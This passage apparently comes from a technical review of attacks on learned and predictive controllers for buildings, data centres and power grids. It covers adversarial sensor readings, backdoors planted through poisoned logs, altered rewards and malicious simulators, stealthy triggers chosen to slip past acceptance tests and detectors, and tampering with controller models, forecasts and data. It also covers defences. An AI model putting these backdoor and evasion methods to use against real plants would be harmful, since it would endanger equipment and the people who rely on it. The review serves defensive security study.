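Changing a policy's commands does not always do much harm. Broda-Milian and colleagues trained policies to charge and discharge the battery of one simulated house, using a year of hourly data from real measurements. If the house's electricity use with no controller counts as 1.00, a policy that chose among 20 levels of charging and discharging reduced it to 0.88. A white-box attack that counted any wrong command as a success changed about 99 percent of that policy's decisions, but use rose only to 0.91 because most of the wrong commands were close to the right ones.

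They then trained a second policy to waste as much electricity as possible and used its choices as targets. Electricity use rose to 3.27, but the false temperature readings were off by several degrees every hour, so anyone looking at the data would have noticed.

The paper's own method, the bifurcation attack, makes the policy discharge when it should charge, or the reverse, without targeting a specific amount. At ε = 0.05, against a policy with continuous actions, it reversed 96 percent of decisions and raised electricity use to 1.24, worse than having no controller. An ordinary gradient attack of the same size reversed 27 percent and raised use to 1.02. Random noise did no significant harm at any size tested, up to ε = 0.2.

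The attack was weaker without a copy of the policy. Using a stand-in network trained on recordings, Broda-Milian and colleagues needed an ε of about 0.13 to cancel all of the 20-level policy's savings, and 0.05 to 0.06 for the policies with a continuous range.

Statistical tests could detect most errors of that size. They did not detect an attack with ε = 0.03 or less, which still raised one policy's electricity use by nearly 10 percent. Comparing the changes from one hour to the next revealed it, because they followed a clearly different pattern from those in the genuine data. However, that test compared a full year of readings with the true values, while an operator would have only past data and would want an alarm within hours.

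The coarse set of commands was the simplest protection in this study. Under the ε = 0.03 attack, a PPO policy with 20 levels lost about a quarter as much as one with a continuous range, because small errors often didn't change the level it chose. In normal operation, the 20-level policy performed about as well as the best continuous policy. The grid-switching policy in Chen and colleagues also chose from a fixed list, but false readings misled it badly. The likely reason for the difference is that neighbouring charging levels have similar effects, while switching the wrong line can be a serious mistake.

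### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training exposes a policy to an attacker while it is still learning. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, tested it on a simulated distribution network with 123 buses, where a policy sets solar inverters, batteries, capacitors and voltage regulators once an hour. They counted how often a voltage strayed more than 5 percent from its normal value during 50 simulated days. The ordinary policy had 650 violations with true readings, 3,000 under an FGSM attack and 5,437 under PGD. The policy trained against FGSM had none under FGSM and 257 under PGD. The policy trained against PGD had none under either attack, and its reward with true readings was slightly better than the ordinary policy's.

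The attacker could shift each voltage reading by 10 percent of the normal value, enough to make a voltage at the bottom of the permitted band appear to be at the top. Chung and Zhang did not test random errors of that size, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from the attacker's choice of errors rather than their size. They also used the same attack settings in training and testing. Zhang and colleagues' learned attacker did further damage to policies that had already gone through robust training, so a perfect score against two familiar attacks is weak evidence that a policy would withstand a new one.

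Against the ordinary policy, FGSM reduced reward more than PGD did but caused far fewer voltage violations. Judging the attacks by reward alone would have wrongly ranked FGSM as the more dangerous.

Adversarial training is difficult to get right. Zhang and colleagues found that simply mixing false readings into the training data often made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. The attacks must be weak enough for the policy to learn the task but strong enough to make it more robust. Chung and Zhang began attacking after 1,000 of the policy's 9,000 training episodes, with a probability of one half. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, that adversarial training usually takes a lot of computing power.

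Grid researchers have also trained policies against opponents that disconnect lines instead of falsifying readings. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train an opponent that could cut one line every 50 steps. Without an opponent, a competition-winning policy kept the grid running for an average of 738 out of 864 five-minute steps. An opponent that cut lines at random reduced this to 55 steps and the trained opponent reduced it to 35, so most of the drop came from losing lines, whichever lines they were. An opponent trained against this policy also reduced a different team's run from 451 steps to 98, so keeping a policy secret offers limited protection.

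Pan and colleagues continued the policy's training with the opponent present. Afterwards, it completed all 864 steps when undisturbed. Under attack, it lasted 333 steps, or just over a day, before a blackout, compared with 46 steps for the version without this training.

*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020), from the French grid operator RTE, describes an opponent that followed fixed rules instead of learning. Once a day it disconnected one power line for four hours, choosing at random but favouring heavily loaded lines. The best policy from a competition with this opponent scored 71 without it and 61 with it. A leading policy from a competition without an opponent fell from 58 to 19 with the opponent added, though Omnes and colleagues acknowledge that one such policy is too few for a firm conclusion. They also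 checked how well each policy had prepared the grid for the loss of any one line. On that test, another opponent-trained policy did little better than a simple program that only reconnects lines.

In two of these studies, policies became better at their normal task, perhaps because the attacks exposed them to a wider range of conditions. In the battery experiment, Broda-Milian and colleagues trained a policy against a learned attacker, and every attack then did less additional harm. But this policy used more electricity than the ordinary policy in normal operation, and even under some attacks. They advised against the method as a general defence for a house but suggested it could make sense for a large storage plant.

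### Faulty sensors

A faulty sensor can mislead a policy even without an attacker. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, cite an estimate that biased and drifting sensors cause more than a quarter of the faults in one common type of ventilation unit. They simulated a learned heating and cooling policy that had to keep rooms between 19 and 24 °C. Every minute, each room's temperature reading had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random value between 10 and 40 °C.

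In a one-room building, the temperature was out of range 0.08 percent of the time with no faults, 1.2 percent when one reading in ten was false and 11 percent when eight in ten were. In the worst room of a four-room building, the corresponding figures were 1.4, 9 and 60 percent. That building's energy cost meanwhile fell by 27 percent, so a manager who judged the policy by the energy bill would have thought it was improving.

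Xu and colleagues added two neural networks. One estimates the temperature from earlier readings and commands, and the other selects either that estimate or the sensor's value as the policy's input. With eight in ten readings false, the worst room was now out of range only 4 percent of the time. The added networks raised the energy bill by only about 0.2 percent when the sensors worked, but at this fault rate the bill was 24 percent higher than with no faults.

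Faults that lasted several minutes were harder to handle. When each fault lasted five minutes and had a one-in-ten chance of starting each minute, the worst room was out of range 43 percent of the time without the two extra networks and 18 percent with them. The estimate relies on recent readings, and during a long fault many of those are wrong. The false readings were random values between 10 and 40 °C, which are fairly easy to recognise as faults. Xu and colleagues did not test slow drift, or an attacker who keeps every reading plausible and targets both the policy and the two extra networks.

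### Filters, smoother policies and certified bounds

Some defences filter the sensor readings without changing the policy. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) tested three such filters on a policy that drives on a simulated motorway. An FGSM attack cut the average reward from 30.6 to 5.9. Adding random noise, reconstructing the readings with a neural network or keeping only their main patterns each raised it to about 7, and averaging the three results raised it to 18.4. However, the attack was not designed around the filters, as a real one might be.

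Another option is to make the policy less sensitive to small changes in its readings. During training, Zhang and colleagues penalised the policy for responding differently to the true readings and to others within ε of them. In tests on video games and simulated robots, this made policies considerably more robust to white-box attacks, and in several cases it also improved performance when there was no attack.

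A less sensitive controller also responds more weakly to real changes. The proportional controller in the invented hall changes its command by 2 units for each degree. If the heat load rises from 10 to 14 units, the hall settles at 28 °C. A controller that changes its command by 10 units per degree would hold the hall at 26.4 °C, but a sensor error of 1 °C could move its command by as much as 10 units instead of 2.

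Certified methods calculate the full range of commands that readings within ε could produce. For the proportional controller, one multiplication shows that an error of up to 1 °C changes the command by at most 2 units. For a neural network, a program must carry upper and lower limits through every layer. These limits are usually wider than the true range, so a policy can fail the test even though no attack within ε would succeed. Researchers have applied these methods mainly to policies that choose from a fixed list of commands, where a certificate can prove that the choice will not change.

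Such a certificate covers the command at a single step. Proving that the plant stays within its limits over the next hour also requires a reliable plant model, or a check outside the policy, preferably with its own sensors. The certificate also holds only for sensor errors up to ε. In the invented hall, the staged policy would pass a test for load readings wrong by up to half a unit, but the faulty load sensor is wrong by a whole unit.

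## Backdoors planted through training data and simulators

The false readings described so far exploit weaknesses that a policy already has, but an attacker who can influence training can add a new one, called a backdoor. A backdoored policy runs the plant normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its readings, and then issues a command that the attacker picked in advance. Researchers have planted backdoors in policies that play games or control simulated robots, and in a few that control real robots, in some cases by altering less than 0.1 percent of the training data. None of the experiments below involved an industrial plant, a building or a power grid.

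### The attacker's two aims

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, write the attacker's aims as two optimisation problems. Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, a⁺ the attacker's chosen command, and π⁺ the backdoored policy. The attacker tries to

maximise the average of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) over the states s, and

minimise the average of |V⁺(s) − V(s)| over the states s.

The first quantity is the probability that the policy issues the chosen command when the trigger is present. The second is the difference in return between the backdoored policy (V⁺) and a normally trained one (V) when the trigger is absent. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) also checks whether a normal policy does equally well with and without the trigger. If it doesn't, the trigger itself may be causing the damage.

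An attacker who uses a backdoor does most of the work during training. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *PNAct* that the trigger can be a simple fixed pattern, whereas misleading a policy without a backdoor takes carefully calculated changes to its readings.

### Where an attacker can get in

A policy depends on data and software from several sources, and each gives an attacker different powers.

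| Source | What an attacker there can change |
|---|---|
| Historical plant logs | Readings, commands and rewards in stored records, but not the training program |
| Simulator or digital twin (a simulator matched to one particular plant) | The readings it returns and how the simulated plant responds to commands, but often not the rewards |
| Outsourced training, or an intruder on the training computer | Readings and rewards during training, and sometimes commands |
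| Downloaded weights | Everything about the training, including its objective |

The deployed cooling controllers rely on some of these sources. Zhan and colleagues trained theirs on more than a year of logs, and Meta trained its controller in a simulator. Because BCOOLER retrained daily, anyone who falsified its sensors for a while would also have altered its training data. The attacker would not have needed access to the reward program, since a false power reading would have changed the reward.

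### Altering readings and rewards during training

Kiourti and colleagues were the first to demonstrate a backdoor in deep reinforcement learning, using six Atari video games. They added a small square to the corner of the screen in some training frames. In those frames, they set the reward to +1 if the policy took the target action they had chosen and to −1 otherwise. Altering 20,000 of 80 million frames, or 0.025 percent, was enough to make the trained policies choose the target action 99 to 100 percent of the time when the square was present.

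In the game Breakout, with the square on the screen, a normal policy lasted an average of 723 frames before losing a life, while the backdoored ones lasted about 25. Without the square, both kinds lasted more than 600 frames. An attacker who could also replace the policy's actions during training did hardly any better than one who could change only the screen and the rewards.

A fixed bonus does not work in every task. The policy's choice depends on all the rewards that follow as well as the bonus, so it ignores the trigger if another command leads to enough extra reward later. In other tasks, it takes a slower route to collect more bonuses, which harms its normal performance. Rathbun and colleagues constructed a small example of each failure and proved that increasing the bonus would not help.

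Their own attack, SleeperNets, waits until a training episode is complete. It then uses the recorded rewards to estimate V(s′), the value of the state that followed the triggered one, and sets the reward for the triggered step to

r = 1 − γV(s′) if the policy chose a⁺, and r = −γV(s′) if it did not.

The action value is r + γV(s′), so the future rewards cancel out, leaving the attacker's command worth 1 and every other command worth 0. A second correction, to the reward one step earlier, keeps the trigger from affecting the values of ordinary states.

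In six simulated tasks, including driving and bitcoin trading, SleeperNets made the policy choose the attacker's action every time. Normal returns were at least 96.5 percent of a clean policy's. In the trading task, the attack altered as few as 0.0006 percent of steps. A version of TrojDRL with the same powers succeeded only 57 percent of the time in a motorway-merging task. However, SleeperNets requires an intruder on the training computer, and its altered rewards can be large enough for an outlier search to find.

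### Poisoned logs

An attacker who supplies or edits the records used for offline reinforcement learning can plant a backdoor without access to the training computer. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) first trained a policy on the original records to earn the lowest possible return, which showed them a bad command for each state. They then added a trigger to 10 percent of the records, replaced the logged commands in those records with bad ones, and gave them high rewards.

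All nine training algorithms tested were vulnerable to the backdoor attack. Across three simulated robot tasks and one driving task, performance without the trigger fell by an average of 3.4 percent. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps, about 5 percent of an episode, performance fell by 47 to 65 percent.

Many offline algorithms, including the one used by Zhan and colleagues, avoid commands unlike those in the logs, which could make crude poisoning less effective. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, designed an attack to get around this by keeping its harmful commands close to the logged ones. They altered only 5 percent of the records, choosing those that a trained value network predicted least accurately, because such records influence training most.

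The attack's effect depended on how often the trigger appeared. In a simulated walking task, a policy trained with a cautious offline algorithm earned a return of 3,430 without the trigger, 452 when the trigger appeared at every tenth step, and 3,166 when it appeared at every twentieth. When the attacker chose the records at random instead, the policy still earned 2,972 with the trigger at every tenth step. A slow-moving plant might likewise recover from a single bad command. In the Chinese server rooms, averaging the commands would have limited one triggered command to a fifth of its full effect.

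Poisoned logs can also destabilise a simpler controller fitted to them, with no trigger at all.

### Policies trained to respect safety limits

Adding safety constraints to training offers little protection if the attacker does the training. Guo and colleagues considered a customer who outsources training or downloads a finished model. In their simulated tasks, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and its average penalty for entering them had to stay below 25. The backdoor's trigger was a particular arrangement of five vases.

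They started from two reference policies, one that obeyed the limit and one that ignored it. For most of training, they rewarded the new policy for resembling the safe one and penalised it for resembling the unsafe one. In one episode out of every 5 to 25, they added the trigger and swapped the reward and the penalty. In one test, the finished policy had an average cost of 22.6 normally and 45.9 with the trigger. The trigger also raised its task reward from 15.9 to 21.7, so someone who watched only performance would have seen an improvement.

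The attack met the paper's criteria for both effectiveness and stealth in 40 of 45 combinations of task and training settings, but those criteria are lenient. One of the successes was a rise in average cost from 24.99 to 25.78, which is tiny compared with the variation between episodes.

### A simulator that changes only the plant's response

The attacks described so far alter rewards or the training objective. A company that supplies a simulator may be unable to do either, because the customer's own program often calculates the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a company can mount an attack without doing either. The attack, called Daze, doesn't even read the rewards.

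It works as follows:

1. Most of the time, the simulator behaves correctly. Occasionally, it adds the trigger to the readings it returns.
2. If the policy responds with the attacker's command, the simulator doesn't carry that command out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the policy chooses again as if nothing had happened.
3. If the policy responds with any other command, the simulator replaces its commands with random ones for several steps. The further the response was from the attacker's command, the longer this lasts.

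Random commands usually lead to poor results, and the customer's own reward program gives them low scores. In a triggered state, the attacker's command therefore has the highest value. It is worth V(s), the same as if the trigger had never appeared. Any other command is worth only the average result of random control.

Suppose someone trains a policy for the invented data hall in such a simulator, and the attacker's command is zero cooling. The penalty each minute is the squared distance from 26 °C. When the trigger appears, the hall is at 26 °C with a load of 10 units. If the policy commands 0, the simulator ignores it, the policy then commands 10, and the penalty is zero. If the policy immediately gives the correct command, 10, the simulator substitutes random commands between 0 and 14 for two minutes. The expected penalty is then 0.25 after the first minute and 0.69 after the second, so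 zero cooling is the better response in training. In the real hall, the equipment would carry out that command, and the temperature would rise by 1 °C a minute, reaching the 32 °C limit in six minutes if the trigger lasted that long.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator always issues the attacker's command when the trigger is present, and is also optimal for the original task when the trigger is absent. The proof assumes that the best policy never chooses commands at random, which is plausible for most plants, and that triggered states never occur naturally. A trigger made from legitimate readings would break the second assumption, though the SleeperNets paper reports that backdoors can still work if such states are rare enough in training. Real training only approximates an optimal policy, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the attack will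 succeed in practice.

In three simulated robot tasks with continuous commands, Daze succeeded 92 to 99 percent of the time when the trigger appeared in 1 percent of training steps. A command counted as a success if it was close enough to the one the attacker wanted. Versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets adapted to these tasks reached at most 66 and 8 percent respectively, even though they had access to the rewards. Near-perfect results in games with a short list of actions may therefore not carry over to controllers that set valve positions or fan speeds. In four Atari games, Daze succeeded at least 97 percent of the time with the trigger in 0.3 percent of steps.

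Rathbun and colleagues then trained policies for two real robots in simulators built to resemble the test areas. The success rates of 92 and 93 percent for these tasks come from simulation, while the paper shows example runs on the hardware. When the trigger was in view, a wheeled robot that normally waited for another robot to pass drove forward and hit it. In the other task, a robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. These runs show that a backdoor can survive the move from simulator to physical robot, but not how reliably it does so.

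### What a trigger could be in a plant

A backdoor trigger such as a coloured square on a game screen has no obvious equivalent among temperatures and flow rates. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) describes a more plausible kind, the in-distribution trigger. It fits within the range of data that the policy expects, but almost never occurs unless someone causes it.

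The trigger in CS-GBA comes closest to showing what this might mean for a plant. Zhao and colleagues set one reading to its 95th percentile, a high but ordinary value, and left the readings that normally move with it unchanged. Suppose the invented hall's policy reads both the heat load and the electrical power drawn by the servers. A load of 13 units is normal on a busy day, and so is the power reading that usually goes with a load of 10, but the two together would be very unusual. An alarm that checks each reading against its own range would not go off, but one that compares the two readings might. Zhao and colleagues did not test their attack against a filter that compares readings.

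A small change in how the system responds to commands can also trigger a backdoor, without any false readings. Wei, Han and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of trigger in *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*, and give a slightly desynchronised motor as an example. They tested the idea only on a simulated robot moving around a grid of 36 squares. The backdoored policy's value fell from 13.49 to 1.27 when the disturbance was active. Part of that loss came from the disturbance itself, since a policy that was optimal under normal conditions also fell, to 7.67.

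Acceptance tests would probably miss a well-chosen trigger. A two-week trial with a decision every five minutes contains 4,032 decisions. If a trigger required four readings to each be in a particular tenth of their range, and the readings varied independently and evenly, the combination would occur on average once in 10,000 decisions. The trial would have about a one-in-three chance of including it. With six readings, the chance would be 0.4 percent. A trigger that required a mismatch between readings that normally move together would be rarer still. Even if the trigger did appear, the test would record only one odd command among thousands, and learned controllers often issue commands that surprise their operators.

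A rare combination of many readings, however, is harder for the attacker to produce on demand. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested this on a real wheeled robot that steered by camera and laser rangefinder. The attacker could place a printed patch on the floor but could not change the laser readings. Three older attacks, including TrojDRL and SleeperNets, succeeded in only 21 to 57 percent of trials. SleeperNets did worst, although it had been perfect in simulation. The researchers' own backdoor, trained with many variations of the patch, succeeded in 83.5 percent of trials with 5 percent of training steps altered.

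If a plant controller takes 50 readings, an attacker who controls only a few of them might face a similar difficulty. The robot result suggests that success rates from games overstate the threat to real equipment, but it comes from one robot in one indoor space. Plants also differ from the robot in speed, sensors and the checks around the controller. BCOOLER, for example, had no policy network that mapped readings directly to commands, so a backdoor would have had to distort its predictions of energy use and temperature. None of these experiments attempted that.

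### Detection and repair

Several methods look for backdoors in the trained network. One, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that forces the network towards a single output. Kiourti and colleagues found that it recovered something close to the trigger when the backdoor always caused the same action, but failed when the trigger caused random actions. They also pointed out that the defences known in 2019 all assumed a fixed list of outputs, which a controller with continuous commands doesn't have.

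Other methods look for poisoned records by the unusual activity they cause inside the network. Gong and colleagues tried two such methods, and the average F1 scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.34. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector would score 1. When very little of the data is poisoned, as in TrojDRL, the altered records may not form a recognisable group.

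A defender can also filter the readings during operation. Vyas and colleagues tested a method that removes anything outside the patterns found in clean data. It removed a white square used as a trigger on the Breakout screen, but it did not remove a trigger that fit those patterns, a missing tile in the game's wall.

Vyas and colleagues then monitored the policy's internal activity instead. They recorded the normal range of activity for 64 artificial neurons over 10,000 clean episodes of a small maze game. Their detector raised an alarm when too many neurons left that range. The best version caught 92 percent of the episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3 percent of the others. If a plant treated each day as an episode, it would get about 11 false alarms a year, which operators could probably tolerate if each alarm switched the plant to the fallback controller. But the researchers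 compared nine detectors at 80 alarm thresholds each using episodes that contained the trigger, and a plant owner who has never seen the trigger could not choose the best detector this way.

Such a detector also needs clean data. Rathbun and colleagues note that a customer whose only simulator is malicious has none. A plant's own operating records could be used instead, if nobody has tampered with them. However, a policy trained in a simulator may show unusual activity on the real plant because the plant differs from the simulator, which would cause more false alarms.

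Attempts to remove backdoors have worked poorly. Gong and colleagues continued training their backdoored policies on clean records, and performance under the trigger changed by between −0.9 and +8.1 percent. This is probably because clean records never contain the trigger, so training on them does not correct the policy's response to it. Training a new policy on trusted data is more reliable, provided the owner can identify such data.

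### Checking where data, simulators and weights come from

Because detection is unreliable, security depends heavily on provenance, which means knowing who produced each part of the training process and whether anyone has changed it since. Kiourti and colleagues warn against outsourcing training for safety-critical uses. The SleeperNets paper recommends isolated training systems, which would block the access its attack requires. In response to the Daze attack, Rathbun and colleagues advise using open-source or in-house simulators so that engineers can inspect the code, although they caution that inspection can fail. Developers often vary a simulator's behaviour at random to prepare a policy for the real world, and an attacker could hide Daze among these variations.

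Replaying recorded commands through a second, independent simulator with the random variations turned off might expose the substituted commands. An owner can also store the original logs where nobody can edit them and compare the training data with that copy. This reveals later changes, but not false sensor readings in the original logs. A digital signature on downloaded weights shows who released the file and that it has not changed since, but a supplier can also sign a backdoored policy.

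Frequent retraining makes it harder to guard against backdoors. A policy trained once needs only one check of its data, simulator and training computer, but a controller that retrains every day takes in new records each time, and someone must decide whether each new version must be approved again.

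## Tampering with a predictive controller's model, costs and limits

Planting a backdoor requires influence over a policy's training. A model-predictive controller can be easier to alter, because much of its behaviour depends on stored numbers that anyone with access to its configuration can change. An engineer can do the same damage as an attacker by accidentally misplacing a decimal point. In simulations, researchers have used false parameters, forecasts and data to raise energy use, push equipment outside its operating range and make controllers unstable.

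### Why the solver still reports success

An attacker can target an MPC controller's plant model, costs or limits. Many of these controllers also need a forecast, such as the next day's weather or electricity demand, and a learned plant model depends on its training data, so an attacker can target the forecast or the data too.

The solver reports success when it finds the optimal commands for the problem stored in memory. It does not compare that problem with the real plant, so it returns the same status message for a tampered problem as for a correct one.

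Suppose the invented data hall has an MPC controller that issues a cooling command every five minutes. In that time, the temperature changes by

0.5 × (heat load − cooling command) °C.

The controller plans one step ahead and picks the command that brings the predicted temperature to 26 °C. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the problem while the heat load is 10 units.

| Part | Change | Result | Do readings match predictions? |
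|---|---|---|---|
| Plant model | Stored effect of cooling doubled | Hall settles at 31 °C | No |
| Costs | Weight on energy of 2 instead of 0.2 | Hall stays at 28 °C instead of 26.2 °C | Yes |
| Limits | Maximum cooling of 9 units instead of 14 | Hall warms by 0.5 °C every five minutes | Yes |
| Forecast | Expected heat load of 8 units instead of 10 | Hall settles at 27 °C | No |

In the cost function example, the controller minimises the squared difference between the hall temperature and 26 °C, plus a weight times the cooling command. A weight of 0.2 saves a little energy by letting the hall run 0.2 °C warmer. If a misplaced decimal point makes the weight 2, the hall runs 2 °C warmer.

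With the false maximum, the solver reports success for an hour. It fails only when the hall reaches 32 °C and no permitted command would hold it at that temperature, although the equipment still has 5 units of unused cooling capacity.

### A doubled cooling effect

The correct model predicts a temperature of T + 0.5 × (10 − command) five minutes ahead, where T is the current temperature. If someone doubles the stored effect of cooling, the prediction becomes T + 5 − command. The controller then commands T − 21 units to bring the predicted temperature to 26 °C.

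| Minutes | Temperature (°C) | Command (units) | Prediction for five minutes later (°C) | Actual temperature five minutes later (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.00 | 5.00 | 26 | 28.50 |
| 5 | 28.50 | 7.50 | 26 | 29.75 |
| 10 | 29.75 | 8.75 | 26 | 30.38 |
| 15 | 30.38 | 9.38 | 26 | 30.69 |
| Eventually | 31.00 | 10.00 | 26 | 31.00 |

The temperature's distance from 31 °C halves at every step. At 31 °C the command is 10 units, which balances the load, so the temperature stops changing. The controller still predicts 26 °C.

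An alarm set at the 32 °C limit would not go off. But if the load rose to 13 units and the controller was given the new value, the hall would settle at 32.5 °C. With a correct model, the same equipment could hold it at 26 °C.

A wrong model need not cause a lasting offset, because the controller can compare each reading with what its stored model predicted and add the difference to the next prediction. With this standard correction, the temperature in the hall still jumps to 28.5 °C in the first five minutes, but it is back at 26 °C after 20 minutes. It then dips to about 25.4 °C before settling at 26 °C.

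This correction relies on sensor readings, so false readings can make it wrong. It also doesn't counter altered costs or limits, because these cause no prediction error. And it can hide the tampering, because the temperature looks normal and the only evidence is a constant correction of 5 °C inside the controller.

For some model errors, the correction makes temperature control worse. If someone halves the stored cooling effect instead of doubling it, the controller overreacts to every deviation. The hall temperature then swings between 25 and 29 °C every 20 minutes with the correction, but ends up alternating between 23 and 24 °C without it.

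### Altered costs and altered limits

*Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) compares attacks on costs and limits in a small fan problem. The controller chooses an air flow and a pressure that minimise power within a permitted operating range. The attacker can falsify either the cost parameters or the limits, and the same numerical bound applies to the total change in each case.

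False cost parameters raised power use by 2 percent, and false limits raised it by 27 percent. Near the optimum, power use changed little as the fan's settings moved, so a false optimum added little to it. Changing a limit that the solution already touches moves the solution directly. Equal bounds on cost parameters and limits are not strictly comparable, since the parameters measure different things, and the ranking could differ in another plant. In the invented hall, a wrong weight on energy matters a good deal.

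The attacker could also use false limits to push the fan outside its real operating range. Power use then fell by 23 percent, so a power meter would not have revealed the possible damage. When the controller compensated for a power-raising attack that was not taking place, the fan went past its operating limit by more than twice as much as it did under the real attack on that limit.

Bakker and colleagues simulated a model predictive controller for one room with a fan, a heater and a chiller. When an attacker introduced errors of up to about 45 percent in the two stored numbers that describe the room's thermal behaviour, power use rose by only 2.2 to 3.7 percent. Overstating the outdoor temperature by roughly half a degree raised power use by 10 to 12 percent. The false temperature led the controller to set the air in the duct too warm, so the heater ran and the chiller removed the extra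 heat. The controller's own estimate of its power use rose by only about 6 percent.

### False forecasts

Forecasts often come from outside the plant, so an attacker may be able to falsify them without entering the control network. Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*, studied a simulated battery that had to meet electricity demand while staying near half full. They used 120-hour stretches of real demand data from the eastern United States. The controller tried to minimize the sum of the squared deviations from half full and the squared amounts of charging and discharging.

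For a controller without hard limits, they derived the most harmful forecast error exactly. Its cost is

extra cost = λ × δ²,

where δ bounds the total size of the error and λ depends only on the plant model and the cost function. The attacker doesn't need to know the true forecast or the battery's charge, and can work out the attack in advance. With bounds of 2, 7 and 20, the cost rose on average by 85, 1,000 and 8,500 percent. Random errors of the same size did significantly less harm.

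These percentages probably overstate the danger to a working MPC controller. In the calculation, the controller fixes all 120 hourly actions at the start instead of replanning at every step, so forecast errors accumulate in the battery's charge. In the invented hall, a load forecast that is 2 units too low leaves the temperature at 27 °C if the controller replans every five minutes. If the controller followed an hour-long plan without using new temperature readings, the hall would reach 32 °C in half an hour.

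Li and colleagues also designed false forecasts to push the controller towards its limits. The largest raised the battery's peak action by 53 percent, to the permitted maximum. Such attacks need not raise the overall cost much, so monitoring costs may not reveal them. A false forecast can also leave the solver with no permitted solution, and the plant then needs a fallback such as BCOOLER's hand-written rules.

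### Poisoned data

Some controllers come directly from recorded data, without a separate plant model. An attacker who alters the records then has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

choose altered records D′ to maximise the harm done by K′,

subject to K′ = the controller that the owner's method produces from D′, with D′ close to the real records.

*Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) tested data poisoning on a method that tunes a controller's constants so that the plant behaves like a chosen reference. The attacker knew the tuning method but not the plant. In simulations of a flexible mechanical transmission, the attacker changed the recorded commands by up to 20 percent of their overall size and the recorded readings by up to 5.7 percent. At those maximum values, 88.9 percent of 512 controllers made the plant unstable. Random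 changes to the commands did much less harm to performance.

When the attacker left the recorded commands intact, almost none of the controllers were unstable. The plant's owner chose those commands, so keeping a protected copy would be an easy defence against this attack.

Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021), in *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, tested the same tuning method on a validated digital replica of the KTH Live-In Lab, a research building in Stockholm. The method could produce efficient controllers, but subtly changing the data made them perform significantly worse.

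*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker who can freely change the recorded plant states can make every stabilising controller designed from them fail on the real plant, even if the recorded commands are intact. The proof covers linear plants and controllers whose command is a fixed linear function of the state. The attacker needs the recorded data, but not a plant model or knowledge of the design method.

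To see why this works in the invented hall, let x be the number of degrees above 26 °C and v the cooling beyond the 10 units that balance the load. Five minutes later, the true deviation is x − 0.5v. The attacker falsifies the records to make it appear to be −x − 0.5v, as if a hall 1 °C too warm would become 1 °C too cold with no change in cooling. A controller designed from these records might reduce cooling by 2 units for each degree above 26 °C, which brings the predicted deviation to zero. In the real hall, the deviation doubles every five minutes, and the temperature rises from 27 °C to 28, 30 and then 34 °C.

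No other linear controller would help. Any controller that is stable according to the false records would, if they were true, multiply the deviation by a factor between −1 and 1 at each step. The attacker has shifted that factor by 2, so on the real plant it lies between 1 and 3 and the deviation always grows. With a shift smaller than 2, some controllers would be stable both according to the false records and on the real plant.

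Digge and colleagues also show how to make the false states form a consistent sequence that a different linear plant could have produced. In their simulation of a chemical reactor, even with moderate noise in the data, the design program reported success but the reactor itself became unstable. However, the false readings grew exponentially and differed greatly from the true ones after a few steps, so someone who knew the reactor would probably notice. Russo and Proutiere's smaller changes would be harder to spot, but their attack had no guarantee of success.

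An attacker can also tamper with data while the controller is running. Data-driven predictive control forecasts a plant's behaviour by combining stretches of past operation that match its latest commands and readings. In *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) altered the six most recent readings but not the stored data from past operation. On a simulated quadrotor drone, this caused more than ten times the tracking error of random changes of the same size. A simple system of two masses and springs was less sensitive. The attacker knew all the controller's parameters, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a typical attack.

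### Checking the data before fitting

Statistical tests can catch the cruder forms of poisoning. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) gives an example in which the attacker replaces the recorded commands with unrelated random numbers from the same distribution. Each number looks normal, but commands have almost no effect in the fitted model. A standard test of whether the commands help to explain the readings exposes the problem. With 1,000 records, the test statistic was 233 for the true data and 0.15 for the false data. Commands also had little effect on the predictions of BCOOLER's first networks, though not because of an attack.

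Another test looks at the residuals, the differences between the fitted model's predictions and the recorded readings. Poisoning often makes residuals larger or makes successive ones correlated, so Russo designed an attack that keeps all these statistics close to their original values. In simulation, it still distorted the fitted model considerably, and the tests showed nothing unusual.

A model that fits its data well may therefore be badly wrong about the plant. Russo recommends combining the tests with prior knowledge of the system, and suggests encrypting the data or adding a hidden watermark to it. Neither encryption nor a watermark helps if the sensor's original reading was wrong.

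### Monitoring prediction errors

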